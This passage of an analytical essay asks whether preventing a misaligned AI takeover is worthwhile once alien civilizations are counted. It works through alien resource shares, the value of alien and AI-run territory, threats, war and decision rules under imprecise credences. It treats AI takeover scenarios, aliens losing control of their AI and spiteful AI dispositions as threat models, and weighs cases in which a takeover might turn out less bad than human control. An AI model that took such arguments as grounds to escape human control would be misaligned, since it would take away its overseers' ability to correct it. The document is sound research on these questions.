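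The self-indication assumption raises f, but it also lowers the chance that anything from Earth expands. It favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, few of which go on to expand, because those that expand would leave less room for observers like us. In the world that best fits the assumption in Cook's simulations, only about 2.5% of civilizations like ours ever become grabby. Weighting worlds by resources largely undoes this effect, since our choices matter little in worlds where nothing from Earth expands. In Cook's example of a world that deserves a lot of weight in decisions, about 90% of civilizations like ours expand.

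### Riché's estimates

Finnveden simulated these steps. He scattered about 100,000 points through space, let civilizations arise at them from the Big Bang until about 60 billion years after it, and had each one spread at 80% of light speed. When possible worlds are weighted by how many copies of us they contain, a civilization from Earth is the first to reach only 5% of the space it could get to. If it never set out, aliens would eventually reach 64% of that 5%, and the rest would stay empty.

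Riché takes the conservative estimate directly from this result. If 36% of our potential resources would go unused without us, aliens would recover the remaining 64%, so f is 0.64.

Aliens in this simulation fill about 98% of the space we could reach. (Only we would ever use the remaining 1.8%, which is 36% of 5%.) The value of f is much lower because it covers only the places we would reach first, and those are disproportionately gaps that others are slow to fill. Earth also formed later than most planets like it, so in Finnveden's model we are latecomers and mostly get such gaps. Riché calculates that f would be about 98% if we were by far the first to expand and about zero if we were by far the last.

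His best guess of 84% comes from Cook's model. He measured areas on a published graph and found that about 16% of our resources would go unclaimed without us. He also guesses, very roughly, that stars burning out before aliens arrived would reduce the 84% to 79%. The agreement between the 64% and 84% estimates is weaker support than it looks, because both models assume that civilizations expand as fast as they can and keep what they take, and give extra weight to worlds that contain more copies of us.

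Without counting copies, Riché concludes that the hypothesis of a crowded universe is mostly false. He puts f at no more than 1% using Finnveden's distribution and no more than 50% using Cook's. The first figure is so low partly because Finnveden assumed that life is extremely rare, to show that counting copies would outweigh even that assumption. Neither figure is a strict limit, because the approximation treats aliens as recovering nothing in any world with fewer than three expanding civilizations per reachable universe. In Riché's own simple model, an average of one per reachable universe is enough to reach 63% of places.

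Riché calls this the causal view, but the label is too broad. As the example above showed, a causal decision theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption should use the high estimates.

### Does more uncertainty mean more aliens?

These distributions may be too narrow, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life. Riché says that widening them would raise his estimate if the extra probability is spread evenly over a large range that includes one expanding civilization per reachable universe.

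He is right for someone who counts copies and has a single distribution. In the example with two worlds, a person who is certain of the sparse world has an f of 0. If she moves 1% of her credence to the crowded world, her average f rises to 0.75. Moving another 1% to a world even emptier than the sparse one would change almost nothing, because that world contains so few of her copies. Without copy-counting, becoming less certain raises f for someone who was sure that the universe is sparse and lowers it for someone who was sure that it is crowded.

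The claim fails for someone who represents her uncertainty with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that each have their own average f. If her probability for the crowded world ranges from one in a million to one in ten, her average f ranges from 0.0005 to 0.88, even with copies and resources counted. She widens her uncertainty by adding distributions to the set, which can lower the bottom of the range as well as raise the top.

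She would still need a reason to include the one in a million. A distribution spread evenly over 200 orders of magnitude gives 0.5% to each order of magnitude, and the frequencies at which civilizations would crowd the universe without filling our sky span at least one or two. Finnveden found that any prior with a non-negligible probability in that range gives broadly similar results. When he varied when planets form, how long civilizations take to develop and how fast they travel, f stayed between about 0.49 and 0.81. A person who counts copies can therefore defend a fairly high minimum for f, unless she has a positive reason to think life is far rarer than that.

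### What range is left

For people who count their copies' choices or accept the self-indication assumption, the evidence puts f between about 0.5 and 0.9. For people who do neither, f could be between almost 0 and about 0.6, though the top of that range requires that long-lived planets can produce civilizations. These limits are rough because they come from a handful of related models.

The spread within each group comes mostly from empirical uncertainty, which better evidence about the origin of life or the planets of small stars could reduce. The gap between the groups comes from the rules. Changing only the rule moves f from at most about 0.01 to 0.64 on Finnveden's distribution, and from at most about 0.5 to 0.84 on Cook's. Astronomy can do little to close this gap. Riché's review cites a calculation by S. Jay Olson that, on the self-indication assumption, a survey of the whole sky that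 found no aliens would lower the estimated density of civilizations by only about a factor of ten, and a large fraction of the universe could still be full of them today.

Someone who is unsure which rule to use might average over them. Riché suggests that evidential decision theory would then almost automatically determine the result, because the stakes are much higher when a choice counts for a vast number of copies. He admits that this isn't fully rigorous. It requires measuring the stakes under both theories on a common scale, and the decision would depend on whichever theory implied the highest stakes, however little credence it deserved. Someone who rejects that step and has no other way to weight the rules is left with a range for f from almost 0 to about 0.9.

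In the toy model's less hopeful case (v_H = 0.2 and s_T = 0.5), the threshold for f v_A was 0.325. If f is 0.9, aliens would have to get 1.8 times as much value as humans from each unit to reach it. If f is 0.5, they would have to get just over three times as much, and if f is 0.1, about sixteen times.

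## Whether aliens would use resources better or worse than humans or AI

Even if the alien share is high, we can conclude little without some view of v_A, the value that alien civilizations produce per unit of resources. Nobody has seen an alien civilization, so any claim about v_A is an extrapolation from evolution and history on Earth. It depends on which values survive evolution and the competition for space, and on whether the species that holds them keeps control of its own technology. It also requires a standard for judging the result, which humans and aliens may not share.

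### The case that we are typical

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, assumes that a civilization from Earth would use resources about as well as others, and calls this the "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis". The simplest argument for it is that we have no reason to think we are special. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* compares this to the principle of mediocrity, that we should assume we are typical until we learn otherwise. Someone who knows nothing about how human ancestry affects a civilization's use of resources should expect ours to do about as well as average. The forum post *Alien counterfactuals* starts from the same assumption because its author sees no good evidence against it.

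Riché also makes the more substantial argument that a civilization must win a series of contests before it can claim much of space, and that the winners will be alike. Civilizations based on the chemistry that produces them fastest, probably carbon and water, will claim most of the space. Only some planets can support complex life for billions of years, and usually one species comes to dominate each of them. Within that species, some regions, states and companies pull ahead of the rest. The last contest is for influence over the first superintelligent AI, and Riché thinks that on Earth the people who matter most might number from ten to ten thousand.

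Evolution may also give aliens some of the same motives as humans. Animals that enjoy eating and suffer when injured tend to leave more offspring. Cooperation can evolve in several ways, such as through helping relatives or building a reputation for being helpful, and these could work on other planets too.

This argument is better at predicting abilities than values. Any species that builds starships must be able to learn from its ancestors and work in large groups, whatever its values. Riché bases his account of the later contests, with its coastal trading regions and technology companies, on human history alone. He also says that his review omits opposing arguments, and he claims only that alien founders are more alike than people suppose. Even if the founders closely resembled us, their descendants might not, because small differences have billions of years to grow.

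### What the 95% figure averages over

Riché guesses that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as ours. He calls this speculative and uses a more cautious 90% in his calculations. He makes this guess mainly because nobody can say much about what any civilization will do over billions of years, and because the arguments that humans are better than average seem to him about as strong as the arguments that they are worse. He thinks we would have to find that humanity was very unusual before we could expect it to do much better or worse than the others.

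An expected ratio can be close to 1 even when the true ratio is certain to be far from it. Suppose that aliens would produce either 0.1 or 1.9 times as much value as humans. Someone who thinks the two equally likely gets an expected ratio of exactly 1. If she can defend only a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 for the higher figure, the expected ratio ranges from 0.64 to 1.36. Defenders of imprecise credences reject assigning equal probabilities here, because the arguments about human and alien values aren't symmetrical. Riché's figure depends on whether one should settle on a best guess anyway, which is a more general dispute.

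He is 50% confident that the ratio lies between 0.90 and 1.05, and 80% confident that it lies between 0.25 and 2.

The ratio is also easy to misread, because it compares aliens with whatever expands from Earth, including a misaligned AI, and not with v_H. In Riché's optimistic scenario, humans succeed in aligning AI half the time. Humans with aligned AI always expand and produce 1 per unit, while a misaligned AI expands half the time and produces nothing. Aligned civilizations therefore make up two-thirds of the cases in which anything expands from Earth, and the average across those cases is 0.67 per unit. If aliens produce 90% of that average, v_A is 0.6.

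With these inputs and his alien share of 0.84, the advantage of preventing a takeover (D) is 0.75. If aliens did twice as well as the average civilization from Earth, the top of his 80% interval, v_A would be 1.33 and D would still be 0.44. In his pessimistic scenario, humans succeed only 1% of the time and v_A falls to about 0.02.

### Selection against concern for suffering

Expansion may also favour some values over others. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, imagines two groups competing to settle space. Both want to create pleasure, but only one minds causing suffering. That group expects that expanding as fast as possible would cause some suffering along with the value it creates, so it slows down to work out how to avoid this. The other group has no reason to slow down, so it takes more territory. Buhler concludes that, all else equal,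 whoever controls most of space will care little about suffering.

This is a special case of a general idea in his series. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* holds that values which encourage expansion will be overrepresented among the civilizations that expand most. Selection can happen between civilizations, or within a civilization as its members compete. He expects much more selection within civilizations, unless a civilization fixes its values early, for example by building them into a powerful AI.

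Compassionate settlers might avoid the handicap by expanding first and acting on their values later. Carl Shulman, whom the post cites, argued that people who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives would expand nearly as fast as people who cared only about expanding. Buhler replies that settlers have to think about preventing wars before they meet anyone, and about suffering in simulated minds before they use such minds to plan the settlement.

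Readers of the two posts doubted that the effect was strong. One thought that selection between civilizations was extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, since the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more power-hungry than average. Another pointed out that if ships can travel at nearly the speed of light, a mildly expansionist civilization spreads almost as fast as a fanatical one. This objection is somewhat persuasive, because the models that give a high alien share also tend to assume very fast travel. Buhler himself says he is deeply uncertain how much the effect matters.

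Strong selection would not clearly favour humans over aliens either. Competition within civilizations would change our descendants too, lowering v_H as well as v_A. But competition between civilizations lowers v_A, which is an average over all the territory aliens hold, without changing what people on Earth care about. Humans who kept control and locked in compassionate values early might therefore use resources better than the typical owner of alien territory.

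### Reasons to expect humans to do better

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that "space colonization by other agents seems worse" than human colonization, whether or not human colonization would be good. They reason that a civilization descended from humans is more likely to want what we would want after careful reflection.

Buhler thinks this is probably true of civilizations that expand slowly but false of those that expand most, because selection would have pushed them all towards the same values. His argument assumes that aliens are about as likely as humans to be sentient and to value things like pleasure, and that whoever is judging doesn't prefer an outcome just because humans brought it about. He fully accepts the assumption about impartiality but is unsure about sentience, so he allows that humans may be somewhat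 more likely than the average expanding alien civilization to spread pleasure.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim concerns the direction of the difference more than its size. If there is an 80% chance that aliens would value the same things as humans, and a 20% chance that they would produce nothing of value, they would produce 80% as much value as humans in expectation, which favours humans only slightly.

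Soares expects a much larger gap. He ranks four possible owners of the region: humans with aligned superintelligence, humans without it, a random evolved alien species, and a misaligned AI. His vague intuition is that value falls by a large factor at each step. He still thinks the alien outcome would be a lot better than an empty universe.

Much of this depends on consciousness. He suspects that human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history. He thinks there is about a one in four chance that his picture of consciousness contains a huge mistake. If it doesn't, he puts the odds at two or three to one that few advanced alien species are sentient. He is more pessimistic about AI, giving a 90% probability that fewer than 1% of randomly built superintelligences would be conscious.

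Soares gives humans without superintelligence an 80% chance of eventually being overpowered, 50% by evolved aliens and 30% by an AI that escaped alien control. His overall estimates for a future in which humans never build superintelligence work out to about 18% for some kind of utopia, 21% for a pretty good outcome, 58% for a mediocre one that usually lacks consciousness, and 3% for a dystopia. He admits he has little argument for his view of how often aliens keep control of their AI.

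He also argues that a species that shares some of our goals is more likely to produce both what we value and what we hate. The best and worst alien futures probably both come from conscious species, and he would not be surprised if random aliens did worse than random AIs. Still, he guesses that shared values help on balance.

### Aliens who lose control to their own AI

A formula can express Riché's point that aliens too may fail to align their AI. Let q be the share of alien-held resources that belongs to civilizations whose evolved founders kept control, and let v_evolved be the value those civilizations produce per unit. If runaway AIs built by aliens do about as well as a takeover AI from Earth would, then

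**v_A = q v_evolved + (1 − q) v_T**

With v_evolved = 1, v_T = 0.1 and q = 0.5, v_A is 0.55, as in the earlier example of aliens like us.

Soares's wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If every civilization claimed the same amount of space, q would then be about two-thirds and v_A would be 0.7. But runaway AIs might expand less often than species that kept control. If the rates were 50% and 90%, q would be 0.78 and v_A would be 0.80. A lower chance that runaway AIs expand therefore raises v_A, but it also lowers f because there are fewer alien owners.

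In the formula, v_A depends on v_T. Suppose someone becomes more optimistic about AI and raises her estimate of v_T by 0.1. With s_H = 0.9 and s_T = 0.5, D falls by 0.05 because the AI from Earth would use resources better. If f is 0.9 and q is 0.5, D falls by a further 0.018 because the aliens' runaway AIs would also use resources better. If a takeover AI were more likely to expand than humans, the second effect would partly offset the first.

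For the same reason, a person with wide ranges for both values can't combine them freely. Suppose she puts v_evolved between 0 and 1, v_T between −0.5 and 0.5, and q at 0.5. Her range for v_A is then −0.25 to 0.75. But if v_T is −0.5, v_A can be no higher than 0.25, so she can't assume that AI from Earth would be terrible while alien territory as a whole would be wonderful. The link between v_T and v_A would be weaker if alien developers made very different kinds of AI from ours. It would vanish only if aliens never lost control of their AIs, or if the AIs that escaped them never expanded.

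### By whose standard?

If a better outcome is one that humans would prefer after reflection, humans have an advantage almost by definition. Soares accepts this. He wants a universe that is good for every kind of sentient being, but he thinks this is a human value that other species may not share. He does not believe in a standard of value that exists apart from minds like ours.

Others think that morality is more like mathematics. One of Tabarrok's readers argued that if there are moral truths, aliens are as likely as we are to find them, and that if values are arbitrary, our descendants are unlikely to keep ours for billions of years. Such a change in values would lower v_H, so even someone who judges by present human values should not assume that future humans would act on them.

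*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* includes an exchange about what impartiality requires if there are no moral truths. Riché answers that if a person values something only because humans value it, impartiality requires them to also value things that aliens value only because their species does. This makes similarity much easier to defend, since aliens no longer have to want what we want. But there is no obvious reason to limit the rule to evolved species, and if what a takeover AI wants also counts, v_T rises too.

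These views have very different effects on D:

- If only humans produce much of value, v_T and v_A are close to zero and D is about s_H v_H.
- If evolved minds converge on the same values and runaway AIs don't, v_evolved equals v_H, but v_A is still lower because some aliens lose control.
- If every advanced mind converges, all the values are equal and D shrinks to (s_H − s_T)(1 − f)v_H. With s_H = 0.9, s_T = 0.5 and f = 0.9, that is only 4% of v_H.

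If human expansion would be good and humans are more likely to expand than the AI, D stays positive in all three cases because aliens never do better than humans in them. Aliens might do better if there are moral truths that they are better at finding or acting on. But finding these truths may not be enough, since *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* finds no reason why values that match the moral truth should be the most competitive.

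At the 2025 symposium with MacAskill, one participant called the similarity hypothesis implausible because he could steer the human future towards what he judged best but could do nothing about alien futures. He added that the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns the total value we should expect from each kind of civilization, not how much difference one more person's effort makes. The participant denied that he had misunderstood.

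The participant's point is a good reason to work on improving the human future. But it shows that v_H is higher than v_evolved only if efforts to steer the future do more good in human civilization than in alien ones, which presumably have reformers too. If he expects human reformers to do better because they share his aims, the disagreement is again about whose standard to use.

### How much suffering counts

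All the cases above assume that human expansion would be good. Tomasik thinks that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it, so for someone who cares only about reducing suffering, v_H is negative.

His earlier figures put v_H at −0.5, and both v_evolved and v_T at −1. With s_H = 0.9 and s_T = 0.5, D is 0.05 + 0.4f. Preventing a takeover is then worthwhile, and more so if aliens are common, because human settlement keeps out AI and aliens that would do worse. But if a takeover AI would fill the region with things that feel nothing, as Soares expects, v_T is 0. D would then be −0.05 even if aliens claimed every unit the AI left behind and produced −1 with each. Someone who counts only suffering should then think that preventing a takeover makes things slightly worse.

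Tomasik suggests that people who share his concern let others pursue human expansion, rather than oppose it, in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering. He also suggests that they try to make any settlement of space more humane.

For people who also count happiness, the sign of v_A is uncertain. In a forum discussion of Tomasik's views, one contributor gave slightly under a 50% chance that settlement inspired by human values would create more suffering than happiness, reasoning that it is unclear whether suffering or happiness predominates in a random collection of minds. But Soares expects alien dystopias to be fairly rare. Neither had much evidence, and even if people knew everything about a future, those who weigh suffering against happiness differently would disagree about its value.

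### How good would aliens have to be?

The link between v_A and v_T is the best-supported constraint. Anyone who thinks humans could well lose control of AI needs a special reason to think that aliens hardly ever do. The view that evolved aliens and humans would have similar motives also has some support, since both come from natural selection, but this doesn't show how similarly they would use resources after billions of years. Riché's 95% and Soares's chance of losing control are guesses, as is any figure for the strength of selection against compassion.

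Because some aliens lose control, the evolved ones have to do even better to reverse the sign of D. In the less hopeful case (v_H = 0.2, v_T = 0.1, s_H = 0.9 and s_T = 0.5), D turns negative only if evolved aliens who keep control produce more than this many times as much value per unit as humans:

| Share of alien-held resources under evolved control (q) | If f = 0.9 | If f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
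| 1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 2/3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 1/2 | 3.1 | 6.0 |

Aliens could produce three times as much value as humans from the same resources, on average. This would be true if nearly all value lies in a few of the best futures, and aliens in control reach one of them 30% of the time while humans in control do so 10% of the time. Nobody has given a good reason to expect a gap that large in the aliens' favour, but the arguments that aliens and humans would do about equally well are too weak to rule it out.

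## What happens when civilizations from different origins meet

If humans and a takeover AI would both certainly expand, aliens matter only through encounters, and the formula shrinks to

**D = (v_H − v_T) + (e_H − e_T)**

The second bracket compares how encounters would go under human control and under the AI. The encounter terms e_H and e_T include gains and losses to the aliens, because the person in the example counts everyone equally. The unit is still the resources that a civilization from Earth would use. A neighbour may hold at least that much, so one very bad encounter could destroy more value than the whole region produces.

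Aliens who would treat any neighbour the same way can't make D, the advantage of preventing a takeover, negative. Suppose they would seize a share x of the region from whoever held it and use that share the same way in both cases. D then becomes (1 − x)(v_H − v_T), so losing half the region halves D but leaves it positive. D turns negative only if encounters go worse under human control than under AI control by more than v_H − v_T.

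### When meetings would happen

Hanson and colleagues expect the first meeting to be 200 million to 2 billion years away, and each expanding civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They assume that civilizations stop expanding where they meet, so their results are not evidence that borders would be peaceful.

Cook's simulations in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* allow for much later meetings. In one of his simulated worlds, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, and observers on Earth have a 50% chance of seeing one within about 1.5 billion years. In another, about 150 arise, and it takes 20 billion years to reach the same chance. A civilization from Earth then gets about half the volume it could have filled alone.

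The probability that there is another civilization to meet depends on the rule for weighting possible worlds. Cook finds that neighbours are almost certain under the self-indication assumption, but that the chance of having any is only about 15% under the self-sampling assumption. If there are none, both encounter terms are zero. He adds that someone who cares about average rather than total welfare would normally favour the 15% estimate, but might still act as if neighbours exist if she expects a lot of trade with them.

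### Borders, trade and shared knowledge

The simplest outcome is that each side keeps what it reached first. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares assumes that the space open to us may end at an alien civilization's "well-defended borders". If defence is much easier than attack, both encounter terms are close to zero, apart from the resources needed to guard the border. The amount needed may depend on reputation. In *Implications of ECL*, a set of notes mainly about cooperation between agents who never interact, Finnveden guesses that aliens would prefer cooperative neighbours to ones prone to conflict.

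Trade would add value. Shipping goods between galaxies would be slow and take many resources, so civilizations would mostly exchange information and promises about how each will use its own territory. The gains are largest when the two sides care about different things, so Soares argues in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* that the strangeness of alien values is good for trade. He writes that a species without consciousness would see our concern for consciousness as an obsession with tiny differences between algorithms. If those aliens were going to run vast computations anyway, they might agree to run conscious ones in return for something we could easily provide.

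An AI that had taken over could make the same deals with aliens, but they would add less value. Suppose a deal makes each party better off by 0.1 by its own standard, and that human and alien standards both count while the AI's goal is worthless. The deal then adds 0.2 if humans make it and 0.1 if the AI does.

The AI might also be a harder partner to satisfy. In Forethought's project ideas, Finnveden lists diminishing returns to resources as a desirable trait in misaligned systems. An AI that cares less about its second million galaxies than its first has less reason to risk a fight for the second million. Many people's preferences also have diminishing returns, but a human civilization run on the principles of someone who values every galaxy equally would lack this advantage.

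Shared knowledge probably matters less. Civilizations that have existed for hundreds of millions of years would presumably know much the same physics and mathematics, though they could still learn from each other's history and moral thinking. Humans who were open to persuasion might use their own territory better as a result, whereas an AI with a fixed goal would only learn to pursue that goal more efficiently.

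Newcomers might also have to learn rules. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom suggests that there are probably powerful beings, perhaps galactic civilizations or superintelligences, whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Humans might follow such rules out of respect, but an AI could follow them just as carefully if it expected punishment for breaking them.

### Threats

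Threats are the most plausible reason that encounters with aliens might go better if an AI had taken over. A civilization that wants concessions will threaten whatever its target cares about. If humans care about happiness and suffering, aliens could threaten to create minds that suffer. If an AI cares only about making squiggles, they would threaten to destroy squiggles. When bargaining fails and the aliens carry out the threat, creating suffering minds is a moral catastrophe, but destroying squiggles matters only to those who value them.

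*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) describes a defence that works in much the same way. "Surrogate goals" would make an AI take a harmless threat, such as a threat to simulate clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its overseers value. A takeover AI with a worthless goal would have this protection by accident, but humans would have to adopt it on purpose. Forethought lists as an open question when a surrogate goal would be credible and stay credible for a long time, especially with humans still involved in decisions.

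But a takeover AI that doesn't mind causing suffering could also threaten compassionate aliens with it, which humans would be more reluctant to do. Human control is riskier if most expanding aliens are callous, because they could threaten humans with suffering, and a takeover is riskier if most are compassionate. The selection against compassion that Buhler describes would make callous aliens more common, so on this point it counts against human control.

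### War

War destroys resources that both sides could have used, so it is puzzling that intelligent civilizations would ever fight. For any war there is usually some settlement that both would have preferred. Clifton and colleagues build on James Fearon's work on wars between states to explain why rational agents might still miss it:

- **Private information.** Neither side knows exactly how strong the other is or how much it minds fighting. One may attack because the other will probably give in, and find itself in a war if it guessed wrong.
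- **Inability to commit.** A civilization that expects its neighbour to grow much stronger may attack now, because the neighbour can't make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later.
- **Incompatible commitments.** Each side may vow to accept only certain terms, expecting the other to back down. If the terms conflict, both have bound themselves to fight.

Advanced civilizations may have ways around the first two problems. They could copy parts of themselves and let the copies inspect each other and report only what the negotiators need to know. They could also jointly build a new AI whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why this might fail, but two of them, competitive pressure and limited abilities, apply mainly to the period when AI systems are first becoming powerful. Both should be much weaker after hundreds of millions of years.

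Their third reason could still apply, because a vast civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that nobody could determine it without running resource-intensive simulations of that civilization. Better inspection also wouldn't prevent incompatible commitments, since each side may have to choose its demands before it knows the other's. Both sides could partly remedy this by committing in advance to another round of bargaining whenever their demands conflict.

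It is hard to say whether humans or a takeover AI would be better at avoiding war. Humans who kept control would presumably have advanced AI to negotiate for them, so both might have the same negotiating tools. An AI with one unchanging goal might keep its promises more predictably than a civilization whose members can change their minds. Distance makes it harder for such a civilization to keep its promises, because messages would take many millions of years to cross a territory of 100,000 galaxies, and one group of settlers could break a treaty that the others wanted to keep.

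Either side could be vengeful. Spite makes war more likely because harming the enemy partly makes up for a spiteful agent's own losses. An unforgiving agent would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept less than it demanded. Evolution can favour spite, and humans are sometimes sadistic. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI training could also favour spite if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, because a system could then improve its ranking by harming an opponent.

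Developers may be able to reduce the damage an AI takeover would do to aliens. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden suggests trying to prevent AI systems, even ones that turn out misaligned, from being spiteful, refusing to compromise, or making rash early commitments. If this worked and the dispositions lasted, e_T would rise, making D smaller.

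### Destruction of one side

If defence is not much easier than attack, the stronger side could eliminate the weaker. The effect on total value depends on how well each side would have used the territory. If an AI seized an amount t of alien territory, the value of that territory would change by t(v_T − v_A), which is a loss whenever the aliens would have used it better.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes transmitting a warning about this danger into space. It suggests aiming first at distant civilizations, such as any in the Andromeda galaxy, because they would have more time to prepare between receiving the message and meeting a paperclip-making AI from Earth.

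Humans might do better because some of us care about strangers. Our record with other species is less encouraging. Kind (2025), in *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, uses that record to infer what aliens might do to us, and the same analogy applies to what we might do to them. The analogy is weak in both directions, since a civilization able to settle galaxies might have very different morals from people who hunt and farm animals.

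How bad it would be to destroy an alien civilization also depends on the values used to judge it. Finnveden guesses that he would value a benefit to a random evolved civilization about 18% as much as a benefit to his own. He gives a one-third chance that his considered values are simple, in which case he guesses that a third of such civilizations would share them. Otherwise, he values their gains at 10% of his own civilization's. He calls these guesses wild, and the 18% figure excludes misaligned AIs and civilizations that care only about their own surroundings. Someone who counts aliens' goals as equal to ours would not apply this discount.

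An expanding civilization may also find aliens who never left their planet. Humans might leave them alone in cases where an AI would take the planet apart for materials. The difference matters enormously to the inhabitants, but it hardly changes e_H or e_T, because one planetary system is a negligible part of the resources at stake.

### Whether encounters could reverse the sign

The size of the encounter difference needed to reverse the sign depends on how much better humans would use resources than the AI, and on how likely a meeting is. If the chance of meeting anyone is only 15%, the difference must be much larger in the cases where a meeting does happen:

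| Chance of a meeting | Difference needed if v_H − v_T = 0.9 | Difference needed if v_H − v_T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | more than 0.9 | more than 0.1 |
| 15% | more than 6 | more than 0.67 |

In the less hopeful case, where v_H is 0.2 and v_T is 0.1, even a small chance that a threat is carried out can make D negative. Suppose that humans will certainly meet a neighbour whose territory is as large as their own and produces 0.2 per unit. Suppose also a 10% chance that bargaining fails and the neighbour carries out a threat to fill its territory with suffering, which would lower its value per unit to −1.3. The loss would be 1.5, so the expected loss is 0.15. If the AI would lose nothing in the same situation, D is 0.1 − 0.15, or −0.05. With the same expected loss, D would be 0.75 if v_H were 1.

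Conquest by the AI would raise D much less. If the AI had a 30% chance of seizing that same territory, and seizing it lowered the value from 0.2 to 0.1 per unit, the expected loss would be only 0.03 and D would still be −0.02. Conquest replaces one use of resources with another, so it matters little when neither use is very good. Executed threats can make things far worse than leaving the resources unused.

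The evidence for any of these numbers is very thin. Bargaining theory supports the claims that rational civilizations could fight and that a threat is most effective when it targets something its victim values, but it doesn't predict how often they would fight or make such threats. The claims that humans would be kinder to aliens, or that an AI would be more spiteful, rest on analogies with human history, evolution and current AI training methods. If conquest is left out of the example, D changes sign when the chance that the aliens carry out their threat against humans passes about 7%. We can't tell from this evidence whether that chance is 3% or 10%.

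## How ranges for the alien parameters make the sign indeterminate

Suppose the evidence about aliens lets a person narrow the alien share f only to between 0 and 0.9, and she thinks aliens might produce between −0.2 and 0.6 units of value per unit of resources. In the less hopeful case (v_H = 0.2, v_T = 0.1, s_H = 0.9, s_T = 0.5, no encounter effects), the advantage of preventing a takeover then ranges from −0.086, if aliens are common and do three times as well as humans, to +0.202, if they are common and harmful. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, she needs a decision rule to reach a verdict.

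### The maximality rule

Let P be her credal set and EV_p(A) the expected value of option A under the distribution p. Maximality is the rule that

**A is better than B if and only if EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every p in P.**

Two options are equally good if their expected values match under every distribution. If neither is better and they are not equally good, they are incomparable. She may choose any option as long as no available alternative is better than it. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* tentatively traces the rule to Sen's 1970 work.

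Preventing a takeover is therefore better than not preventing it only if D is positive under every distribution in her set. Here D ranges from −0.086 to +0.202, so prevention is neither better nor worse, and the two options aren't equal either. She is permitted either to do the safety research or not to do it.

Mogensen compares the rule to a theory of vague words, on which a man is definitely bald only if he counts as bald wherever we reasonably draw the line. Similarly, a person with a credal set definitely prefers one option only if she would prefer it however she reasonably made her beliefs precise.

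Mogensen's main example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, and the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Saving a life looks clearly better, but Mogensen argues that, on any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the expected difference between the two donations comes from effects in the distant future. Changing the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might be enough to decide the comparison, and nobody knows which donation would raise that risk. He thinks the evidence is ambiguous enough for a rational person's credal set to contain at least one probability function that favours Make-A-Wish. Under maximality, she then need not prefer the malaria charity, although she has no reason to prefer Make-A-Wish either.

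Mogensen admits that he cannot prove her credences must be so spread out, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of which credal set a given body of evidence supports. He appeals to intuition and thinks the burden of proof is on those who disagree. He expects similar results for work against extinction and AI risk, because there is little evidence that such work achieves its aims. Uncertainty about aliens also raises doubt about whether achieving those aims would be good.

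### What other rules would say

Mogensen considers two rivals. Under the "liberal rule", a person may choose any option that is best under at least one distribution. Under the other rule, which he calls Γ-maxmin, she must choose the option with the best worst case, meaning the highest minimum expected value. An invented example separates all three. It has four options and a credal set with only two distributions:

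| Option | Value under the first | Value under the second | Maximality | Liberal rule | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | +5 | −2 | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| X | −2 | +5 | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| Y | +1 | +1 | allowed | ruled out | required |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Unlike W, Y beats doing nothing under both distributions. Yet under maximality she has no reason to choose Y over W. Anthony DiGiovanni accepts this consequence in the third post of his 2025 sequence, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*.

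With only two options, the liberal rule and maximality always agree, so they give the same verdict on preventing a takeover. Choosing the option with the best worst case does give a verdict, but it depends on which alien parameter is in doubt. With the ranges for f and v_A above, human control is worth at least 0.162 and a takeover could be worth as little as −0.04, so the rule favours prevention. Suppose instead that humans and the AI would both certainly expand, and that the only doubt is how much humans would lose to alien threats, up to 0.15. Human control could then be worth as little as 0.05, while a takeover is worth 0.1, so the same rule favours letting the takeover happen. Mogensen objects that the rule forces people to act as if their most pessimistic estimate were correct.

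Maximality has faults too, such as permitting people to turn down a sure gain. Suppose someone is offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if some statement is false and costs $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. But if the person's probability for the statement ranges from below 0.4 to above 0.6, maximality permits them to decline each bet and so miss out on the $5. Mogensen knows of no rule that is better on balance, and claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out.

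*A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in an Effective Altruism Forum competition, objects that the rule depends only on the ends of a range. If the probability that pausing AI lowers existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65, maximality permits supporting a pause, opposing it or ignoring it, even though most of the range is above one half. A defender can answer that "most of the range" matters only if the parts of the range have weights, and the person who gave the range declined to assign any. The note also claims that the rule treats this person the same as someone who thinks the probability is exactly one half, but the sweetened bet showed that the two cases differ.

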